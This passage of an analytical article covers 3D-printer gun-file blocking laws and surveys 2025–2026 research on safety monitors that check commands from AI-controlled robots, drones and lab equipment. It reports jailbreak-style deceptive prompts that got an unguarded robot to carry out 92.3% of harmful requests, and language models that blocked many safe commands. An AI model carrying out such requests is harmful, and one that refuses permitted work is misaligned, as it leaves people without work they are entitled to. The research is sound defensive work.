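California and New York define blocking technology in almost the same words. Both require a 3D printer to refuse a file unless an algorithm has first determined that the file would not produce a firearm or a prohibited part.

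No existing detector can determine that a file is not a gun part. It can report only that the file doesn't resemble anything in its library, or the examples it was trained on, closely enough to raise an alarm. That would rule out a gun part only if the detector could recognize every gun part that anyone might print.

The difference matters most for new designs. Columbia University warns that its detectors will miss a device that is not in their catalog, and considers this the most likely way for a detector to fail in practice. A printer under either law would approve such a device for printing, as it would any harmless object.

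Linux's eBPF verifier, by contrast, blocks unfamiliar dangers as well as familiar ones. The printer laws ensure only that every job is scanned, yet they have many of the drawbacks of a strict default, because harmless jobs have to wait for the scan and can't start if the scanner breaks down.

Columbia's researchers suggest that future detectors judge whether a shape could work as a gun part, rather than whether it resembles a known one. Biologists have a similar goal in function-based DNA screening. But a mechanical part's function also depends on its material and the parts around it, and the file may not specify either.

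### What a million print jobs would look like

The false-positive rate would affect how the laws work in practice much more than the detection rate would. Nobody has published the share of print jobs that are gun parts, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose again that 100 of every million jobs are gun parts, but that a detector catches 95% of them.

| False-positive rate | Gun parts stopped | Harmless jobs stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
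|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 95 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the printers stop about 10,000 jobs, and 95 of those stops are correct. The middle row uses the highest rate that Columbia's test could not rule out. At Columbia's target of 0.01%, about half the stops are correct. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch only four more gun parts, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would prevent 9,899 harmless jobs from being stopped.

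The result also depends on how rare gun parts are. If only 10 of every million jobs were gun parts, fewer than one stop in ten would be correct even at the 0.01% rate.

Even a low false-positive rate can also stop many harmless jobs when many printers are in use. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that there are more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If 3 million printers each ran 50 jobs a year, a 1% false-positive rate would stop 1.5 million harmless jobs a year. A 0.01% rate would stop 15,000, which a company could plausibly review by hand.

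Neither law requires anyone to hear appeals or to review refusals, as experts do for DNA orders, though regulators could add such a rule. A printer owner at home may see only a refusal. California legislators were therefore right in June to require limits on false positives, and the final law is worse for omitting those limits.

### The case for making it harder

Supporters want to stop guns at the point of manufacture. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, as saying earlier state laws relied on prohibition and deterrence, while this one would offer prevention. Everytown pointed to criminals who sell untraceable guns and to "teenagers tempted to use a home 3-D printer". One San Jose teenager had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a bedroom.

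The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited an Everytown report that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. However, the California Senate Committee on Public Safety notes that California agencies recovered 23% fewer ghost guns (guns without serial numbers) in 2023 than in 2021. Both trends can be real because only some ghost guns are 3D-printed. The decline makes the problem look less urgent, but it does not show that 3D-printed guns are becoming rarer.

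The argument is strongest for casual makers. A teenager who downloads a popular design is likely to use a file that detectors already recognize, and Columbia's detectors did well on known designs. Even a refusal that a determined person could overcome adds effort and gives people more time to reconsider. Central banks made a similar argument when they aimed their detector at people who might print a few banknotes at home.

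Nobody has measured this effect for guns. Several of Everytown's examples involve people accused of running gun-making operations, including a 22-year-old in Santa Rosa from whom police seized more than 165 guns. Someone that committed is less likely to give up after one refusal. The effect would also appear slowly, because neither law adds detectors to printers people already own.

Everytown has at times promised more than making guns harder to print. Its *Printing Violence* urges lawmakers to regulate the technology so that it is "impossible to use a 3D printer to print a gun". The June draft was more realistic and ruled out requiring perfect detection. The law is easier to defend if supporters present it as a way to reduce the number of printed guns.

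The industry is divided. The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation in both states, but Decker told Lieb that it will not work and is more of a political statement. Printago, which makes software for managing print jobs, refuses to build file scanning into its product. Several aerospace and manufacturing firms opposed the California bill even when it exempted some industrial printers.

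### Shared shapes and lawful makers

Critics' most familiar objection is that gun parts look like other things. 3D Printing Industry reports that one critic gave a door hinge and a tool housing as examples. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that makes a semi-automatic weapon fire automatically. Columbia's detectors raised few false alarms on ordinary objects, so the problem may be smaller than critics claim. A fairer test would include many harmless objects chosen because they look like gun parts.

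Even perfect shape recognition would not be enough to determine whether a print is legal, because the law sometimes depends on who is printing. Licensed gunsmiths in New York may legally make parts that the state's detectors will have to block for everyone else, so the state lets them buy printers without detectors.

Gun-rights groups object to the goal as well as the method. The National Rifle Association describes homemade guns as an American tradition and says the measures restrict only people who follow the law. The California Rifle and Pistol Association argued that the bill would raise prices, burden lawful hobbyists and violate the Second Amendment.

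In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found little danger of a Second Amendment violation because the bill regulates sales of machines, not guns. It was less certain about free speech, since courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as protected expression. In August, a federal judge in Texas struck down federal rules on unfinished gun components. Schwaar (2026) argues in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means* that the decision raises new constitutional questions for laws such as New York's.

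### Who sees the files

A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told California legislators that printers lack the computing power to scan files. Manufacturers would therefore have to scan every job, including designs for medical devices or protest equipment, on their own servers. A company might worry about sending unreleased product designs to a printer manufacturer. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) says the legislature's amendments failed to address the risks to privacy, speech and consumer rights.

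Files can technically be scanned on the user's computer instead of a server. Columbia ran its detectors on a laptop in about a tenth of a second or less per file, and many people already prepare their print jobs on a similar computer. Such a computer is usually fast enough, even if the printer's own chip is too slow.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to use a server. If every customer's computer contains the detector, someone can study it, and manufacturers may not want to distribute anything derived from the restricted library. SecureDNA solved a similar problem with encryption that hides both the order and the hazard list, but its method relies on exact matches between pieces of DNA. Gun-part detectors need approximate matches, which are much harder to compute on hidden data.

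Regulators could still protect privacy by requiring local scanning where possible, or by making companies delete files after each scan. Neither law contains such a rule, so a manufacturer that scans customers' files on its servers could also keep them.

### Open firmware

Many hobbyists use open-source firmware such as Klipper to repair old printers, add features and try new ideas. 3D Printing Industry's *California Bill Targeting 3D Printed Firearms Passes Assembly* warned that the designs in the bill's earlier draft could affect open-source printers. The Free Software Foundation and the repair company iFixit were among the bill's opponents.

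The conflict arises because the laws require blocking technology to be capable of *ensuring* that no job starts without a scan, and firmware that owners are free to change can't ensure this. The digital locks that Schneier compares to print blocking generally depend on preventing owners from changing their own devices. Regulators who take "ensuring" literally may have to prohibit open firmware on new printers. If they instead accept reasonable resistance to tampering, hobbyists could keep more of their freedom and the detector would still stop many casual attempts to print gun parts.

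Open-source image editors avoided this conflict because banknote detection remained voluntary and the EU never adopted the proposed mandate. The conflict is harder to avoid under the printer laws, which apply to every new printer sold in the state unless it is exempt.

The June draft's handshake option was meant as a compromise. An approved program could scan a design and sign it, and the printer's firmware could remain open as long as it checked for the signature. The signature would certify only that the program had found no match, and the requirement would still limit owners' freedom to remove the check. California's final law does not mention the handshake or the other two designs, so ASTM and the Department of Justice will have to decide whether an open-source printer can comply.

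## Checking the commands of AI-driven machines, 2025 and 2026

The printer laws cover what a machine makes. Engineers who use AI models to control robots, drones and laboratory equipment have mostly checked how the machine behaves while it works, which is easier to define. In tests from 2025 and 2026, their checks prevented most collisions and kept drones inside permitted zones, usually with little loss of useful work. The checks were less reliable when safety depended on what an object was for, or on hazards that nobody had written down.

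### A simple controller behind a complex one

The AI model that steers a machine is usually a neural network, too large and irregular for engineers to prove safe in every situation. Runtime assurance avoids the need for that proof, because a simpler program limits what the machine does while it runs. Engineers call the best-known design Simplex. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in engineering, traces it to 2001 and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, the design works like this:

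1. A capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks how close the machine is to an unsafe state.
3. If there is enough margin, the machine carries out the action.
4. If not, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified takes over. It may do no more than brake.

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the tool on the 200 mm axis moves at up to 100 mm per second, and the brakes can slow it by 500 mm per second every second. Stopping from full speed takes 100² / (2 × 500) = 10 mm. If the monitor checks the position 100 times a second, the tool can travel another 1 mm between checks, so the backup must take over once the tool passes 200 − 10 − 1 = 189 mm. Doubling the top speed would quadruple the stopping distance and move the switch to 200 − 40 − 2 = 158 mm.

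This calculation does not depend on the AI's program. Engineers prove once that the backup can stop the tool from any state the monitor allows, and that proof covers every command the AI might send. Necula and Lee's 1996 method required a separate proof for each new program. However, a monitor that measures only position keeps the tool out of the last 11 mm of the axis, even for slow, harmless moves that a monitor measuring both position and speed could allow.

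Simplex works only if the machine has a safe state it can reach in time. A robot arm can stop and many drones can hover, but a laboratory robot can't unmix two chemicals, so some checks have to come before the action. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes validators, which accept or reject a whole plan in advance, and filters, which change an unsafe action just before the machine performs it. It warns that a filter blocks only the violations its model of the machine can predict. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), most checks on AI proposals for physical machines happen before the plan runs.

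Engineers also have good reason to keep checking while a machine is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no amount of design work and testing can guarantee that the machine will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

### Obstacles and boundaries

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports tests, with and without a safety shield, of a real robot that moved to places its users described in words. The robot succeeded in 61.1% of runs in both conditions. It collided with something in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none of the 18 runs with it. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield may not be zero.

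In one of the failed runs, the robot's tracking system gave it the wrong position. The robot still avoided obstacles because the shield used a separate laser sensor. A monitor that relied on the same faulty position as the AI could have made the same mistake.

Robot arms are harder to protect because any part of the arm, or anything it is holding, can hit something. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used a filter based on a control barrier function, a number that stays positive while the arm is clear of obstacles and reaches zero at contact. The filter limits how quickly that number can fall. Suppose the number is the gap in millimeters and the limit is twice the current gap per second. The arm may then approach at up to 100 mm per second from 50 mm away, but only 20 mm per second from 10 mm away.

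On a standard set of simulated tasks, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The arm also completed more tasks with the filter, presumably because a collision often ruins the task. But about one run in eleven still had a collision. The mathematical rule inside the filter did not make the whole system safe, because the filter has to work out where the obstacles are from sensor data, and no proof covers that step.

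Other safeguards do reduce performance somewhat. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) present a method that finds a safe region and restricts the AI to movements within it, with a formal limit on the probability of a collision. They report less than half the performance loss of the best earlier safeguards.

For drones, the rule can be a geofence, a boundary on a map. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, treat the language model that commands the drone as untrusted. A server between the model and the aircraft checks every command, including against a geofence that the model does not control. In 110 trials designed to make an aircraft leave its permitted zone, none did. Eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of their flying missions in simulation, so the checks can't have stopped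 many legitimate missions.

*PEACE* (2026) describes a similar layer that reduces any commanded altitude above the limit to the highest permitted one. The layer cancels any command to cross the horizontal boundary and reports the failure so that the model can plan again. Both rules depend only on geometry, so engineers can verify the layer without analyzing the language model.

A milling machine needs a more detailed map, and Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes dividing the workspace into small cubes and marking the ones that clamps and other fixtures occupy. A language model writes the G-code, and software works out which cubes the tool would pass through, treating the tool as slightly larger than it is to allow for physical error. A prover accepts the program only if the tool and the fixtures never occupy the same cube. If they overlap, the model receives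 the line number and location, then rewrites the program.

This check would catch the clamp at 100 mm that a simple axis limit misses, but not a clamp that an operator moved after the software read the design files. Lee's paper is a proposal for a system, so it is weaker evidence than the robot and drone tests.

### When the rule depends on meaning

Some researchers have tried to check broader rules, such as "do not harm people". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system built for a wheeled robot whose plans came from a language model. Its three rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

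A second language model, which never received the user's instructions, turned these rules into exact conditions for the robot's current surroundings. It wrote them in temporal logic, a notation for rules about which events may happen and in what order. An ordinary program then checked the robot's plan step by step and replaced the plan if it broke a condition.

The researchers tested 70 harmful requests in three settings. When they used deceptive prompts, the robot carried out 92.3% of the requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, or 5.2% if the attackers could see RoboGuard's internal workings. All ten safe tasks still went ahead.

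Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the plan-checking step always enforces the conditions it receives, so they attributed the remaining failures to missing or wrong conditions. In some tests, for example, the second model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, SafeGate, on 230 household and workplace commands. A language model lists each command's possible hazards and matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. Fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it or ask for more information. SafeGate stopped all 100 unsafe commands and 6 of the 83 safe ones.

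SafeGate can also convert the templates into formal conditions and check the robot's plan against them with an automated solver. The test on 230 commands did not include that stage, so the result mainly supports combining written rules with an AI's judgment about hazards.

Obi and colleagues tested RoboGuard on the same commands. It accepted 39 of the 100 unsafe commands and blocked 21 of the 83 safe ones. They wrote the test and built one of the competing systems, so the comparison is not neutral. But their result is compatible with RoboGuard's perfect score on ten safe tasks, because a system that blocks a quarter of safe tasks would have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row.

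In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to turn laboratories' existing written safety rules into checks on a simulated laboratory robot. For instance, a rule against mixing two chemicals becomes a condition that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. The software checks this condition before every pour, transfer or mixing step.

Even with conditions that people had labeled by hand, LabGuard caught only 54 of 70 unsafe scenarios and stopped 4 of 30 safe ones. It missed the other 16 because its rule language could not express certain kinds of hazards, such as reactions that release heat. When AI translated the rules, the system caught 41. Yang and colleagues' main result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, compares a trained translator with an untrained one, so it does not show how much guarding a robot reduces unsafe events.

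| Study | What the check covered | Test | Unsafe results | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* | Obstacles | 18 runs of a real robot with the shield | Collisions in 27.8% of runs without the shield, none with it | None measured |
| Ramos Silva and Burke | A drone's permitted zone | 110 attempted violations | No aircraft left the zone | At least 90% of missions completed with 8 of 11 models |
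| Ravichandran and colleagues | Privacy, injury and hazardous areas | 70 harmful requests in three settings, 10 safe tasks | 92.3% carried out without the check, 2.3% with it | 0 of 10 safe tasks |
| Obi and colleagues | Hazards in household and workplace commands | 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands | 0 of 100 accepted | 6 of 83 safe commands |
| Yang and colleagues, hand-labeled rules | Laboratory hazards | 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios in simulation | 16 of 70 missed | 4 of 30 safe scenarios |

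The tests differ too much for the rows to serve as a ranking. Still, the rules about obstacles and boundaries needed only a few measurements, while the broader rules required a person or an AI to anticipate what could go wrong.

Engineers can write exact limits for speed, force, temperature and location because sensors measure them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists similar limits for automated laboratories, including the capacity of containers, the space between objects, the maximum speed for shaking a sample and which chemicals are compatible. None of these limits covers the customer's purpose, and checking one command at a time can't show what someone will later assemble from individually harmless parts.

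### The drones that stopped refusing

Drone geofencing is the best example of a checkable rule that ordinary people used for years. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the small-drone market, introduced it in 2013. As Fortune (2015) explained, the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot when the drone was in or near a restricted area, and the drone would not enter the restricted airspace.

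The map was a list of forbidden places, but it worked well as a specification because the rule restricted location itself. Pilots could see the zones before they took off. Whether a drone was inside a zone depended only on its position, not on its design or who was flying it.

DJI replaced the blocking with warnings in the United States from January 13, 2025, after similar changes in Europe that began in January 2024. According to DJI (2025), the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who enters one now gets an alert and decides whether to continue.

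DJI gave several reasons in a later post. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not chosen to require geofencing. They had instead required most drones to broadcast an identification signal, which makes it easier to find a pilot who breaks the rules. DJI's old zones also followed an international standard for airports that did not always match the FAA's maps, so some pilots were unsure where they could fly.

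DJI's most persuasive reason was that its unlocking process delayed lawful flights. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system and still have to apply to DJI, wait for a person to review the application and then install an unlocking license. These delays especially harmed emergency services. Drones could instead have accepted the FAA's approval as a signed certificate, which would have removed DJI's review and kept the block for pilots without approval.

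DJI also wrote that geofencing had always been for education rather than enforcement. That claim is hard to reconcile with a drone that could not enter a zone until DJI unlocked access. The company reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change, but gave no figures.

Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that some people suspected retaliation. The announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step toward possibly banning DJI drones. DJI denied any political motive, and the earlier European change supports its account.

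The announcement also came days after a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. Moore points out that the aircraft's path seems to have stayed outside the temporary no-fly zones in force that day, so geofencing might not have prevented the collision. Geofencing protects only the areas marked on its map, and an emergency can begin before anyone updates the map.

Governments are still working on ways to keep drones out of restricted areas. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) promises better digital maps of restricted zones and a study of the technical conditions for future geofencing. Its stated aim is to keep compliant drones from entering sensitive areas by accident, a more modest goal than stopping attackers. *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has proposed a process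 for restricting flights near certain fixed sites in the United States.

### New designs against new updates

AI can produce new designs quickly, and developers have to make sure their detectors recognize them. When DNA screening missed AI-redesigned proteins, the fix took about ten months. But developers don't need a separate update for every variant. Columbia University's gun-part detectors recognized thousands of disguised versions of one device, so the work of updating a detector depends more on how many new families of designs appear than on how many files people create.

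A limit on movement, such as the 200 mm rule, applies equally to every program, so it needs no update when someone invents a new product. It does need one when the machine or its surroundings change, for example when a workshop fits a longer tool or moves a clamp. Those changes are usually rarer than new designs, and the person who makes them knows about them.

### Finding a proof against checking it

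Necula and Lee's prover took at least two thousand times as long to find a proof as their kernel took to check it. AI is making proofs easier to find.

The Linux proof checker Keel, which has 65,000 lines of AI-assisted proof, is good evidence of this. Previously, a team of three would have had to write the proofs itself or settle for a less thorough result. However, the line count doesn't show what the project cost, and there is no handwritten version to compare it with.

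The AI's mistakes matter little in this work because the checker rejects bad proofs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* gives a simple example in which a robot stacks blocks according to plans from the language model GPT-4. A validator approves only plans that obey the rules and reach the goal, so the robot never follows an invalid plan. A model that succeeds once in ten tries needs ten attempts on average, which takes more computing time but does not make the robot less safe.

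Checking can take a lot of computation, though. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that reasoning about common forms of temporal logic is very demanding in the worst case. With known methods, the time can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. Designers can avoid much of this computation by keeping the rules short, or by proving a runtime monitor correct once instead of requiring a proof with every command.

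### Writing the specification

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications right. A better prover would not have helped LabGuard with the 16 hazards that its rules could not express, because there was nothing to prove about them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that a formally valid plan can also miss what the user meant by safety when it rests on a wrong assumption about the surroundings.

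The labor is also harder to hand over to AI. LabGuard's collection began with 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical references and experts. Five people reviewed every rule and every reworded version, 812 examples in all, and settled disagreements by majority vote. AI can draft such rules, but the 13 hazards that LabGuard lost during translation show that someone still has to check the drafts. A proof checker can confirm that a plan satisfies a formula, but not that the formula expresses what a chemist meant, because that meaning isn't written in mathematics.

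Some kinds of rule take far more work than others. A technician can measure an axis in a few minutes, and the measurement is useful for every job the machine does. For a rule about harmful products, people would have to agree on what counts as harmful and revise the definition as science changed. They may end up writing a list of known dangers, which is what a detector already uses.

### Commands that are safe but can't pass

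Every check stops some legitimate work, but engineers can often design the check to repair a command instead of refusing it. A drone that flies slightly lower than the AI commanded can usually still finish its survey, so PEACE can adjust the altitude. A milling machine that changed a movement in the same way would make the wrong part, so Lee's design sends the program back to the AI for another attempt.

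Other commands need clarification from a person. SafeGate requests it when an important fact is missing, such as what is in a bottle that the robot has to deliver. This works if someone can answer quickly. In DJI's case, the pilots had permission to fly, but the drone could not confirm it and the company took too long to do so.

Detectors also stop legitimate work, and when forbidden jobs are rare, most alarms may be false. When the criteria are secret, users have trouble fixing a refused job. With a movement limit, they can see which command broke the rule and by how much.

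### Why detectors may keep their place

AI also improves detectors. The best argument for detectors is that they don't require an agreed definition of safety. People can often recognize a dangerous situation they could not have described in advance, and an AI model can learn to do something similar from examples.

A test by Obi and colleagues gives some support to this view. They asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the commands without a written list of hazards. Neither model accepted any of the 100 unsafe commands, while the two systems that relied on formal constraints accepted 26 and 39. But both models were too cautious with the 83 safe commands. GPT-4o held up 40 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash held up 73.

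Both models are old by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones may well be better at recognizing harmless commands. If so, a detector could become the more practical choice for open-ended household work, where nobody can list every hazard. It would still give no guarantee against an adversary who keeps looking for a command it misclassifies.

A system can also combine the two approaches. In SafeGate, a language model looks for hazards, and fixed rules block any command with a hazard that has no template. The command stays blocked until a person writes one, so engineers can use the AI's judgment to find gaps in their specification before the robot moves.
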